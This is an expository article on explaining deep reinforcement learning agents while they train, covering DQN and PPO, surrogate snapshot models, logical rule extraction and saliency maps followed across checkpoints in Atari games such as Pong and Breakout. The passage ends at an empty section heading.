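# Interpreting a deep reinforcement learning agent while it learns

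## How an agent learns features, and what it means to explain it during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent contains a neural network, which lets it work from raw input such as the pixels of a video game. The network has to build its own internal description of the screen, with little beyond the reward to guide it, because no programmer describes a ball or a wall to it.

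Interpretability researchers try to work out what such internal descriptions contain. Most of their work examines networks that have finished training, but some of it tracks the descriptions as they form. How hard it is to track them, and what doing so might be useful for, depends on how an agent learns. The main example here is a small one, an agent that plays Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth.

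### The learning loop

At each step, the Pong agent receives a *state*, here the last few frames of the screen, and picks an *action*. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording*, Dao, Mishra and Lee gave their agent six actions: stay still, start the game, move up, move down, move up faster, and move down faster. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and zero on every other step. The game ends when one side reaches 21 points.

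A good policy has to look further ahead than the next reward, since a move made now may decide a point much later. The agent therefore tries to maximise the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the setting that Dao and colleagues used, a point won sixty steps later counts for about 0.55 of a point won at once. A *value function* estimates the return in advance: V(s) is the return to expect from state s, and Q(s, a) the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Under the best possible play, Q obeys the Bellman equation:

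Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The value of moving up now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move from the next screen.

The agent learns all this from sparse rewards. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent choosing its moves at random needs about 2,230 steps on average to win a point in Pong.

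### Learning values and learning a policy

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms that work without a model of their environment are either value-based or policy-based. Value-based algorithms estimate Q and derive the policy from it, while policy-based algorithms adjust the policy directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) has a chapter on each.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the standard value-based example, the Deep Q-Network (DQN). The network estimates Q for every action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. To train the network, the algorithm takes a recorded step and computes a target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the network's own estimates for the next state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error (y −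 Q(s, a))². Correcting one estimate with another is called *bootstrapping*.

DQN draws the recorded steps from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and sampled random batches of 32 steps from them. Learning from frames in order is inefficient because successive frames are almost identical. Random sampling also mixes older and newer play, which smooths over sudden changes in the agent's behaviour. After ten million frames, their agent averaged a score of 20 in Pong, compared with −20.4 for random play and −3 for an expert human.

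In a policy gradient algorithm, the network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. An action's *advantage* is how much better than expected it turned out. In many such algorithms, an additional output or network, called the critic, estimates V to provide the expected value. Schulman and colleagues designed Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to prevent large updates, which can ruin a working policy. The objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clips it to a narrow band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. PPO doesn't use a replay buffer. After each round of updates, the agent plays again with its new policy and learns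 from the new experience.

### From pixels to features to actions

Agents from both families can use the same kind of network. Mnih and colleagues' network takes a stack of four greyscale frames, cropped to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame would not show which way the ball is travelling. The first layer slides 16 small filters across the image, each covering a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The second slides 32 filters across the first layer's outputs. A third layer, of 256 units, combines the second layer's outputs, and the output layer computes one Q-value per action as a weighted sum of those 256 activations.

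The activations that a layer computes from an input are a *representation* of that input. A *feature* is one unit, or one direction across several units, that responds to a particular property of the input. A Pong network might learn one feature for the height of the ball and another for the gap between the ball and the agent's own paddle, but the training procedure doesn't require either. The 256 units form the *penultimate layer*, the last one before the outputs. All the information the agent uses to choose an action passes through this layer, and many studies measure the representation there.

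To turn this network into a PPO agent, an engineer replaces the Q-values with action probabilities and typically adds an output for V. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) describes a shared representation with separate output heads as typical in the field.

### Why the features keep changing

A Pong agent has no fixed set of images or fixed labels to learn from, unlike a network that learns to recognise cats from labelled photographs.

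An agent's training data change as it learns because its own behaviour produces them. Mnih and colleagues give an example in which the agent's best action is to move left, so its training samples come mostly from the left-hand side. If the best action switches to the right, the samples switch too. In Pong, a beginner misses nearly every ball, so its experience consists of serves and lost points. Long rallies enter the data only after the agent has learned to return the ball, and they include situations that were rare in its earlier training. The run that Dao and colleagues recorded followed the order one would expect. After 300,000 training iterations, the moments their method singled out led directly to lost points. At 1.5 million, the agent could handle the ball only at close range, and by 1.9 million it was also moving well while the ball was far away. This account is the researchers'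 interpretation of a handful of stored frames.

In value learning the targets move as well, because the target y contains the network's own estimates and so shifts whenever the weights change. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds that errors can cause later errors, because an overestimate for one screen enters the target for the screen before it. The true values also change as the policy improves, because the same position is worth more to a player who can win from it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) names bootstrapping, the shifting distribution of visited states and policy improvement as separate sources of instability.

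A replay buffer reduces these shifts but doesn't remove them. In the original DQN runs, the buffer held only the most recent tenth of the agent's experience, so early play eventually dropped out. PPO has no replay buffer, so each change in behaviour directly changes its training data. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) describes the effect on the critic, which trains on states visited by one version of the policy and then has to evaluate states visited by the next.

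A finding made about the network in mid-training may therefore stop being true later. A unit that tracks the ball after a million steps may respond to something else, or to nothing, after two million.

### What the score and the loss leave out

Engineers normally track training by plotting the agent's average score. Mnih and colleagues found this curve very noisy, because a small change in the weights can lead the agent to quite different states. They got a smoother curve by averaging the highest predicted Q-value for each screen in a fixed set. Like the score, this average is a single number. It measures how much reward the network predicts, but doesn't show which parts of the screen the prediction depends on.

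The loss is an even worse measure of what the agent has learned. A Pong network that predicts zero for every action on every screen has learned nothing, yet its loss is close to zero, because nearly all rewards are zero and so are the predictions used to compute its targets. In policy gradient methods, the loss is even less closely tied to learning. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, from its Spinning Up course, states, "The loss function means nothing." The example code in *Part 3*, a lesson from the same course, builds the loss from the log-probability of each action multiplied by the return of its episode, using data that the current policy has just collected. After one update, the data no longer match the policy, so a falling loss does not guarantee better play.

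Pong also shows that an agent can score very well while relying on the wrong feature. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is nearly always level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues measured a 99.6% correlation between the vertical positions of the two. They had trained agents that make decisions through readable concepts, such as the distance between two objects, and noticed that a Pong agent was choosing its moves based on the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. They then tested ordinary deep networks, trained with PPO or DQN, on a version of Pong that hides the opponent while it keeps playing, and performance fell to the level of random play.

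Removing the paddle makes the screen unfamiliar as well as less informative, and the unfamiliarity may cause some of that collapse. The researchers also used a variant in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they draw the same conclusion. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influence the output, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player.

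Delfosse and colleagues call the shortcut previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had raised the same suspicion about agents trained in a custom version of Pong against an opponent that always tracks the ball. The problem is not limited to Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents with several algorithms and architectures on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. The agents' performance dropped by a large amount, while people handle the simplified games without difficulty.

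An agent's policy can also change during training while its score stays the same, because two policies with the same return can follow quite different rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extracted logical rules from agents and compared the rules across training. The comparison showed how the policy for each action developed, which the overall return does not measure.

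### Finished networks, checkpoints and live runs

Suppose an engineer wants to know about the paddle shortcut. There are three points at which to look for it.

An explanation based only on tests of the final weights may show that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle, but not when it began to do so, or whether it followed the ball earlier in training and then stopped.

*Checkpoint analysis* can answer those questions. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. The engineer passes the same frames through each checkpoint and finds the first one in which moving the opponent's paddle changes the action. This work usually happens after the run, so there is time for slow methods, but it is too late to fix problems during the run. Other researchers can repeat the analysis. Its resolution depends on how often the engineer saved the weights.

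A *live explanation* appears during the training run, early enough to act on. An engineer who sees the shortcut forming can stop the run or change the opponent. But the method has to keep up with training and explain a network that is still changing. Dao and colleagues worked this way, fitting a small, readable model to the agent as it learned. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) also takes this approach, giving its agents an extra layer that produces saliency maps (scores for how much each part of the input matters) during training. A map produced during a run is a live explanation only if a person or an automatic check uses it before the run ends.

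### The case for explaining during training

The complaint that existing methods analyse neural networks only after learning has converged goes back to a 2018 paper by Dao and colleagues. They found just two earlier attempts at visualisation for reinforcement learning, and criticised one of them, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), for covering only converged policies. That criticism was mistaken, because Greydanus and colleagues list how agents evolve during learning among the three things their saliency maps show. The general point still holds, since most work did analyse only trained networks.

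Dao (2022), in *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, turned the complaint into a programme. Understanding the learning process, Dao argues, would let engineers fix errors, make learning more efficient and give insight into how the agent decides. Earlier methods fell short of this on four counts:

- They were slow. Some needed long training of their own, others heavy computation for each picture.
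- They gave no instant feedback on a new decision.
- They left too much to read. A person might have to compare saliency maps for a great many inputs before seeing a pattern.
- They stopped at explanation, and did nothing to improve the agent.

Each of these claims can fail. Watching a run helps to fix errors only if somebody finds a fault sooner, or finds one that tests on the finished network would have missed. Showing a gain in efficiency requires comparing training with and without the explanations, using the same total resources. Insight is the hardest to test. A plausible story about a few frames is weak evidence for it, and better evidence would be that people who have seen the explanations predict the agent's behaviour more accurately. A fair objection to explaining an agent during training is that someone who only needs to know why a deployed agent moved its paddle up can examine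 the deployed network, and may not need its history.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

Few papers on explainable reinforcement learning still try to explain the learning process. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled three surveys of the field and sorted the papers by what they set out to explain. They counted 192 on the policy as a whole, 105 on single actions, 11 on trajectories, 3 on the agent's objective and 17 on learning, or about one in twenty. Even 17 may be too high, because the survey category behind that count also includes methods that trace a policy to parts of the task, such as its rewards. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have no heading for the learning process. Their four groups cover explanations by input feature, critical moment, influential training data and readable model, and only the work on training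 data is closely related to explaining learning. Veronese and colleagues (2026) still find limited emphasis on objective analysis of training.

The counts miss some relevant research. Studies of why training becomes unstable measure the same changing representations without calling the result an explanation, and developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in neural networks stage by stage, arose largely outside the literature these surveys cover. Researchers who study behaviour have also begun to look at training. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) follows PPO agents with recurrent memory from undirected exploration, with choices spread widely, to confident and selective action, and concludes that planning emerges progressively. Growing confidence alone would not show this, because an agent can become just as confident in a shortcut, so the conclusion depends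 on the study's other evidence from behaviour and from the agents' internal representations.

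## Small readable models fitted alongside the agent

An engineer who cannot read a network can fit a simpler model to its outputs and read that instead. Refitting this *surrogate model* during training tracks what the agent has learned. In DRL-Monitor, which Dao and colleagues tried on Pong, the surrogate reproduces the agent's Q-values from a small set of stored moments. Veronese and colleagues instead fit logical rules to an agent's choices at successive checkpoints.

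The sparse model in DRL-Monitor was originally used as the agent itself. Lee and Anderson's *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Relevance Vector Machines* used it in place of a neural network to learn Q-values for two classic control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and balancing a pole. *Sparse Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, 2017) developed it into a memory of important experiences, called snapshots, that was meant to keep the agent from forgetting. It depended on hand-designed state variables, so it was poorly suited to raw pixels. Dao and colleagues used a deep network as the agent instead, and used the sparse model only to monitor it.

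### How DRL-Monitor chooses its snapshots

The agent was a Double DQN, a variant of DQN that picks the best next action with one copy of the network and evaluates it with another, slower-moving copy. For each recorded state and action, the monitor takes p, the penultimate-layer activations, and writes the action a as a point in the plane: left is (−1, 0), right is (1, 0), up is (0, 1). A product of two kernels, or similarity functions, then compares any two state-action pairs:

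k(x, xᵢ) = kₛ(p, pᵢ) × kₐ(a, aᵢ)

Each kernel has the form exp(−g × squared distance), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Because the two kernels are multiplied together, the same screen with a different action counts as a different situation. Dao used g = 1 for actions in a later experiment. With that setting, the similarity is about 0.14 between left and up, and about 0.02 between left and right.

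The surrogate approximates each Q-value as a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples:

Q̂(x) = w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + …

An example with a positive weight raises the predicted value of similar situations, and one with a negative weight lowers it. Sparse Bayesian learning keeps the list of examples short by assuming at the start that every weight is probably near zero. A separate number αᵢ for each weight sets how strong that assumption is. If the best αᵢ is infinite, the weight is exactly zero and the example is removed from the list.

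Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, worked out when this happens. It depends on two quantities:

sᵢ = φᵢᵀ C₋ᵢ⁻¹ φᵢ

qᵢ = φᵢᵀ C₋ᵢ⁻¹ Q

Here φᵢ lists the candidate's similarity to every sample in the batch, and Q lists the samples' Q-values. The matrix C₋ᵢ = σ²I + Σ φₘφₘᵀ/αₘ combines the noise variance σ² with the contributions of all the other examples in the model. The quality factor qᵢ measures how well the candidate helps explain the Q-values beyond what the others explain, and the sparsity factor sᵢ measures the penalty for including it. If qᵢ² > sᵢ, the algorithm keeps the candidate and sets αᵢ = sᵢ²/(qᵢ² − sᵢ); otherwise it removes the candidate. Faul and Tipping proved that this is the single best choice of αᵢ while the others are held fixed, so the algorithm can update the candidates in any order without making the model worse. *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation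 for Sparse Bayesian Models* (Tipping and Faul, 2003) uses this result to build a fast algorithm that adds and deletes examples one at a time.

Take three invented screens, A, B and C, all with the same action and with Q-values of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4. A and B have a similarity of 0.5, and C resembles neither. Let σ² be 0.5 and the model be empty. For A, φ is (1, 0.5, 0), and C₋ᵢ⁻¹ simply multiplies by 2:

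s = 2 × (1² + 0.5²) = 2.5

q = 2 × (1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.6

Since q² = 6.76 is more than 2.5, A stays, with α ≈ 1.47. The other two candidates then have to justify themselves with A already in the model:

| Candidate | s | q | q² | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 | 2.60 | 6.76 | keep |
| B, after A | 1.49 | 0.89 | 0.79 | leave out |
| C, after A | 2.00 | −0.80 | 0.64 | leave out |

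B would have passed in an empty model, because q² = 4.84 exceeds s = 2.5. It fails here because A already accounts for much of its value. C fails because its value is too close to zero to distinguish from the assumed noise.

The surviving examples next have to pass a filter, which discards the whole fit unless it clearly beats a constant guess:

√Σ(Q̂ − Q)² < τ × √Σ(Q̄ − Q)²

Q̄ is the average Q-value. The three-screen model gives A a weight of about 0.66, and its error is 0.58 times that of the constant guess. Dao and colleagues set τ to 0.5 for a maze and 0.1 for Atari games, so they would have rejected this fit at either setting. When τ is 0.1, the surrogate must account for more than 99% of the variance in the Q-values.

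The monitor permanently stores examples from a successful fit as snapshots, each with its raw image, its action, and the mean and variance of its weight. If a new snapshot has a similarity above 0.99 to a stored one, the monitor updates the stored weight instead of adding the new snapshot. In these experiments, the newest weight replaced the old one. The stored snapshots are also included in the data for the next fit. A snapshot whose weight has fallen to about zero stays in storage but is no longer *active*. To explain a new decision, the monitor retrieves the three active snapshots most similar to the current situation.

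### What the snapshots showed

In the maze, a grid of 8 by 8 blocks, the agent loses 1 point for each move and 5 for hitting an obstacle or the edge, and earns 30 for reaching the goal. Negative snapshots were active early and midway through training, but only positive ones remained at convergence. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the replay buffer, which by then contained mostly successful moves. If they are right, the change in snapshots is partly due to a change in the data. A snapshot of a collision can lose its weight because the agent has stopped colliding, whether or not the network still values that move correctly.

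They also started the trained agent from a part of the maze it had rarely explored. It took a suboptimal route, and they used the most similar snapshots to find the wrong decisions.

The Pong run ended with 764 snapshots, of which 221 were active. Dao and colleagues based their account of the agent's progress, from losing points to handling a distant ball, on only the three snapshots with the largest absolute weights at each stage. At 1.9 million iterations, these three also showed a harmful combination of state and action. The trained agent repeatedly beat its opponent with the same shot, hitting the ball with the edge of its paddle, and the three most relevant snapshots at that moment all showed much the same position.

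MsPacman, in which the player eats dots while avoiding ghosts, produced 993 snapshots, of which 236 were active at the end. At 300,000 iterations, the strongest snapshots involved standing still, and Dao and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning that it should keep moving. At 1.2 million, the strongest snapshots involved food. At 2.4 million, one negative snapshot showed a move to avoid when near a ghost, but two positive ones showed the agent heading for food with a ghost close by.

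Dao and colleagues conclude that the agent overvalues food, and call this the key reason Double DQN plays the game worse than humans. They suggest that the replay buffer may hold too few negative rewards. This is the most useful kind of result a surrogate can give, because an engineer could rebalance the buffer and see whether the agent starts avoiding ghosts. Dao and colleagues left that test for later in their 2018 paper, so the only evidence for the diagnosis is two pictures. Dao's later work on using snapshots to improve training changed the buffer in a different way.

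### Fewer snapshots, larger errors

Nearly a thousand snapshots are too many for a person to study. In chapter 6 of the dissertation, Dao attributes this number to the product kernel, which requires separate snapshots for nearly identical screens if the actions differ. The revised version explains a PPO agent and approximates V(s), so it no longer compares actions.

The method also hides parts of the screen that have little effect on the agent's choice. It computes how strongly each region of the first layer's output affects the probability of the chosen action, averages this over several noisy copies of the frame, and rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. It then blanks everything below a threshold, passes the masked frame through the network, and uses a linear kernel to compare the resulting activations. Screens that differ only in the blanked regions now look alike, so one snapshot can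 represent all of them.

Dao tried five thresholds. The error is the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's estimate of V and the network's.

| Mask threshold | Breakout snapshots | Breakout error | Pong snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (no mask) | 414 | 0.0 | 357 |
| 0.2 | 152 | 1.30 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 128 | 1.39 | 82 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 1.56 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 124 | 1.82 | 78 |

Nearly all the reduction in snapshots comes from raising the threshold to 0.2. Dao describes a further decreasing trend, but at higher thresholds the Breakout count goes up and down, and the Pong count is always higher than at 0.2. The Breakout error keeps growing as the threshold rises. Each brick is worth one point in this set-up, so even the smallest masked error is larger than the reward for a brick. Dao meant the fitting to stop once the error fell below 0.1. No masked Breakout fit reached that level,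 so all four must have run to the limit of 2,000 steps.

The perfect fit without a mask is unsurprising because the PPO network computes V as a linear function of the same activations. A linear kernel with enough snapshots can therefore reproduce V exactly, whatever those activations represent. The drop from 764 to 357 snapshots in Pong is hard to interpret because Dao changed the agent, the target and the kernel at the same time.

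Which snapshots the method picks depends on its settings. When Dao raised the Breakout threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, a different frame of the same kind replaced one of the agent going for the last brick. In the examples shown, the kinds of moment picked changed less than the specific frames, so it would be unwise to read much into the choice of one frame over another. Dao suggests grouping related snapshots as a next step.

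### Logical rules from successive checkpoints

Veronese and colleagues use inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples. At each checkpoint, they record what the agent did in a range of states. They translate each state into predicates, simple statements they defined in advance, such as "there is a requested shelf one cell to the north". A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that implies the actions the agent took and excludes those it didn't. One of the rules it found for a warehouse robot amounts to "move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north".

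To measure how well the rules match the agent, they define an *activation rate* for each action:

activation rate of a = (steps where the agent took a and the rules imply a) / (steps where the agent took a)

If a robot loads a shelf 50 times and the rules call for loading on 40 of them, the activation rate for loading is 80%. The measure ignores steps on which the agent did something else, so a rule with no conditions, such as "always move forward", would score 100% for moving forward. ILASP's search makes such rules less likely, but the activation rate would not reveal one.

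The rates developed differently in the three domains:

- **Warehouse.** Two robots cooperate to deliver requested shelves, and each sees only a box of 7 by 7 cells around itself. The rate for the full rule set rose from about 8% to almost 30%. Loading accounted for much of the rise, while the rates for movement hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues point out that loading has one clear purpose, whereas a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns.
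- **Simple Adversary.** Two agents defend a target from a third, which doesn't know which of two landmarks is the target. The defenders' rates rose together for all actions. The adversary's rates for moving up and down fell to zero, because the landmarks often lay almost level with each other and it had nearly stopped moving vertically.
- **Intersection.** A car crosses a junction by slowing down, speeding up or holding its speed. The rates for slowing down and speeding up were high, and the rate for holding speed was lower, since a car may hold its speed in many different circumstances. The paper's text describes a DQN agent here but its captions describe a tabular one, so it is unclear how far this case bears on deep networks.

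The warehouse figure is low even at its peak. Veronese and colleagues define the rate for a full rule set as the sum of the rates for its actions, so 30% is not strictly a share of all decisions, but however it is interpreted, the rules miss most of what the robots do.

In the warehouse, the activation rate levelled off before the reward curve did. The robots may have learned early what to do in each kind of situation, then earned more reward by improving their timing and coordination. Or they may have kept improving in ways the rules could not express, since the predicates describe only nearby shelves, robots and goals. Such improvements could not raise the activation rate. The rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

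A second measure, *semantic distance*, suggests that the policy itself had not settled. The semantic distance between two rule sets is the share of implied actions on which they disagree, averaged over a fixed set of states. Distances between the agents' rule sets kept changing after the reward had levelled off. The activation rate can stay flat during such changes because the rules can match the same proportion of an agent's choices while the choices they match change. An early plateau in the activation rate is therefore a weak reason to stop a run.

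### What a good fit leaves open

DRL-Monitor measures how similar two screens are by comparing the network's own activations, which change during training. Early on, two screens may have a similarity above 0.99, so the monitor stores only one of them, even if the network later responds to them very differently. Dao reports, from later experiments on Atari games, that the activations typically take about 400,000 steps to form, and that the monitor can correctly pick out relevant experiences only after that. If those steps are comparable to the iterations in the 2018 paper, the earliest Pong and MsPacman snapshots were taken too early to be reliable.

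Dao's later version rescales each activation by its running mean and standard deviation. This corrects for a unit whose range drifts, but not for one that starts responding to something else. Because DRL-Monitor keeps the raw images, an engineer can at least pass old snapshots through the current network and compare them again. Hand-made predicates avoid the problem, since "carrying a shelf" means the same at every checkpoint, but they limit the rules to features the researchers thought of.

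The evidence that snapshots explain anything comes mostly from looking at them. Dao and colleagues did not check whether someone who had studied the snapshots could predict the agent's next move, or whether a different run would lead to the same explanation. In the dissertation, Dao warns that surrogates perform worse than the network they approximate and can therefore mislead.

A surrogate can also match the network's outputs without revealing what they depend on. In the Pong shortcut found by Delfosse and colleagues, the agent relies on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. A snapshot is a complete frame that includes the ball and both paddles, so a person looking at it will naturally assume that the agent is following the ball. The surrogate's predictions may well reflect the paddle's influence, because they use the network's activations, but the snapshot doesn't show it. Rules can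 hide the shortcut too if their vocabulary includes the height of the ball but not that of the opponent's paddle. ILASP could then produce sensible rules about the ball, because the two heights are almost always the same.

An engineer could check this by moving the opponent's paddle in the stored frames and comparing how much the network's output and the surrogate's output change. Neither group reports such an experiment. The closest is a test in which Veronese and colleagues altered the rules, for example by replacing "carrying a requested shelf" with "carrying the wrong shelf", and recalculated the activation rate. In the warehouse, the rate fell most when they altered the parts of the rules about what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were. The rules clearly depend on those two facts, but the test left the network's input unchanged, so it cannot show that the network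 depends on them too.

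## Saliency maps followed across training

Researchers use saliency maps to study which parts of the input the network's output depends on, a question left open by the snapshots and rules. A map gives every pixel a score, usually drawn as a coloured overlay on the frame. Researchers often call a high score "attention", although most of these agents have no built-in attention mechanism. They can compute maps for the same frames at successive checkpoints to follow how the network's dependence on each object changes during training.

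### Three ways to score a pixel

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, sort saliency methods into three families.

*Gradient methods* score each pixel by the derivative ∂Q/∂x, which measures how quickly the output Q changes with small changes in the pixel's value x. Standard software for training networks can compute this derivative.

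*Perturbation methods* alter part of the image and measure the effect. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch, which makes the position of anything inside it less certain, and compute

S = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred one, and π is the list of scores the network gives the actions before converting them to probabilities. The method centres the blur on every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels needs 256 blurred copies.

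*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output value and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to the units below in proportion to what they contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a version for Atari agents in which only positive contributions count:

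Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁺] Rⱼ

The activation of unit i is xᵢ, the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above is wᵢⱼ, and the ⁺ sign replaces negative numbers with zero. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

Take an invented network with two inputs, the brightness of the ball, b, and of the paddle, p. Both are 1.

h₁ = max(0, 3b + p) = 4

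h₂ = max(0, 2p − b) = 1

Q = h₁ + 2h₂ = 6

LRP starts with 6, of which h₁ contributed 4 and h₂ contributed 2. The ball and the paddle contributed to h₁ in the ratio 3 to 1, so the ball gets 3 of the 4 and the paddle gets 1. The ball's contribution to h₂ was negative, so the paddle gets the whole 2. Each object ends up with 3.

| Method | Ball | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 5 |
| Perturbation (set the input to 0) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
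| LRP, positive contributions only | 3 | 3 |

The methods disagree because the ball raises Q through h₁ and lowers it through h₂, and the two effects nearly cancel. The gradient and the perturbation score measure the net effect, while this version of LRP ignores the decrease through h₂. It therefore gives the ball as much relevance as the paddle, although removing the paddle changes Q three times as much as removing the ball does.

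### The first maps of agents in training

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents for 40 million frames each on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and compared checkpoints 10 million frames apart. They computed saliency maps on frames from games the fully trained agents had played. Each agent had a policy and a critic, so each frame had two maps, one for each.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The early maps were diffuse. Later, the policy's map centred on the ball and the paddle, while the critic's map was strongest at the upper left corner, where strong agents dig a tunnel so that the ball can bounce behind the wall. Half-trained Space Invaders agents had high saliency on the shield in front of their ship and seemed to fire without aiming, but later agents aimed. In Pong, the maps shifted only slightly, towards the ball.

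These findings come from example frames, and their explanations are guesses. As the ball approached, the trained Pong agent's map showed little except the agent's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and needed to check the ball only occasionally, but they did not test this by altering the game.

They did build one case in which they knew the right answer. They trained agents to imitate an expert, and for some of them they encoded the expert's most likely move in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. The other agents got random hints. Nobody could tell from their play which agents relied on the hints, but the maps clearly marked the hint pixels for those that did.

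Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of one Breakout agent from each group, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The share who correctly chose the agent that had no usable hints rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. Since every student saw the plain videos first, some of the improvement may come from watching the agents twice. Even with the maps, about 42% chose the wrong agent or could not tell.

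The maps also led Greydanus and colleagues to a possible cause of poor play in MsPacman. Several partly trained agents had little saliency on the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that getting caught by a ghost brought no negative reward. Dao and colleagues had blamed a similar weakness in their agent on a replay buffer with too few negative rewards. If their version of the game used the same rewards, the weakness came from the game's scoring, and rebalancing the buffer would not have fixed it.

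### Measuring the shift in Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced visual impressions with a measurement. They trained six DQN agents on Breakout and saved each one 200 times, once per epoch of 100,000 updates. A fully trained agent then played a game, from which they took 500 early frames and 500 late ones, and they passed the same frames through every checkpoint. For each object they computed its relative relevance:

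r = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

If the ball covers 1% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance, r is 10.

The ball's relevance rose first, before the agents could play moderately well, and the paddle's followed a few epochs later. The tunnel areas at the sides of the wall began to gain relevance after 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off after around 80 epochs. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain this order by how soon each object affects reward. The ball's position predicts an immediate gain or loss, the paddle affects rewards a little later, and a tunnel takes many steps to build.

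The network's design and its training data both changed this sequence. An agent with no hidden layer between its image filters and its outputs learned to focus on the ball and paddle very early but never on the tunnel, and it returned only about three balls in four. With a replay buffer of five million steps instead of one million, the shift to the tunnel came later and more abruptly, and the tunnel ended up with more relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the delay to poorly played early games, which stay longer in a larger buffer.

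When they repeated the analysis with gradient maps, the tunnel never appeared. The highest scores lay around the ball, not on it, because a ball there would change the predicted values most. The evidence that the agent focuses more on tunnels as it trains therefore depends on the choice of saliency method.

### Comparison with human gaze

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared agents' saliency maps with human attention. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games, with five runs per game, and computed perturbation maps for the same 100 frames from each game at several checkpoints. Agents often reach screens that expert players never see, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate network on eye-tracking data to predict where an expert would look.

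The correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Across checkpoints, this resemblance had an average correlation of 0.813 with the game score. Guo and colleagues also measured how closely the agents' maps matched a map of moving objects, and this match had a correlation of only 0.404 with the score.

More than half of the final resemblance to human gaze existed before training, since even untrained networks respond to conspicuous objects. The correlation between this resemblance and the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that increase during training will correlate. The comparison with moving objects makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't show that more human-like attention causes better play.

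A more practical use of the gaze data is to sort an agent's mistakes by cause. Guo and colleagues collected the frames just before an agent lost a life. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of exploration, the agents' maps were less human-like than usual in these frames and tended to miss what an expert would look at, such as an approaching enemy. In *MsPacman*, the maps were more human-like than usual, and in one example the map marked the ghost but the agent ran into it. This suggests that the *Montezuma's Revenge* agents had failed to learn which objects matter, while the *MsPacman* agents had learned this but chose badly. Greydanus and colleagues had found the ghosts missing from their agents' maps, so the same weakness in play may have different causes in different agents.

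### Untested claims and insensitive maps

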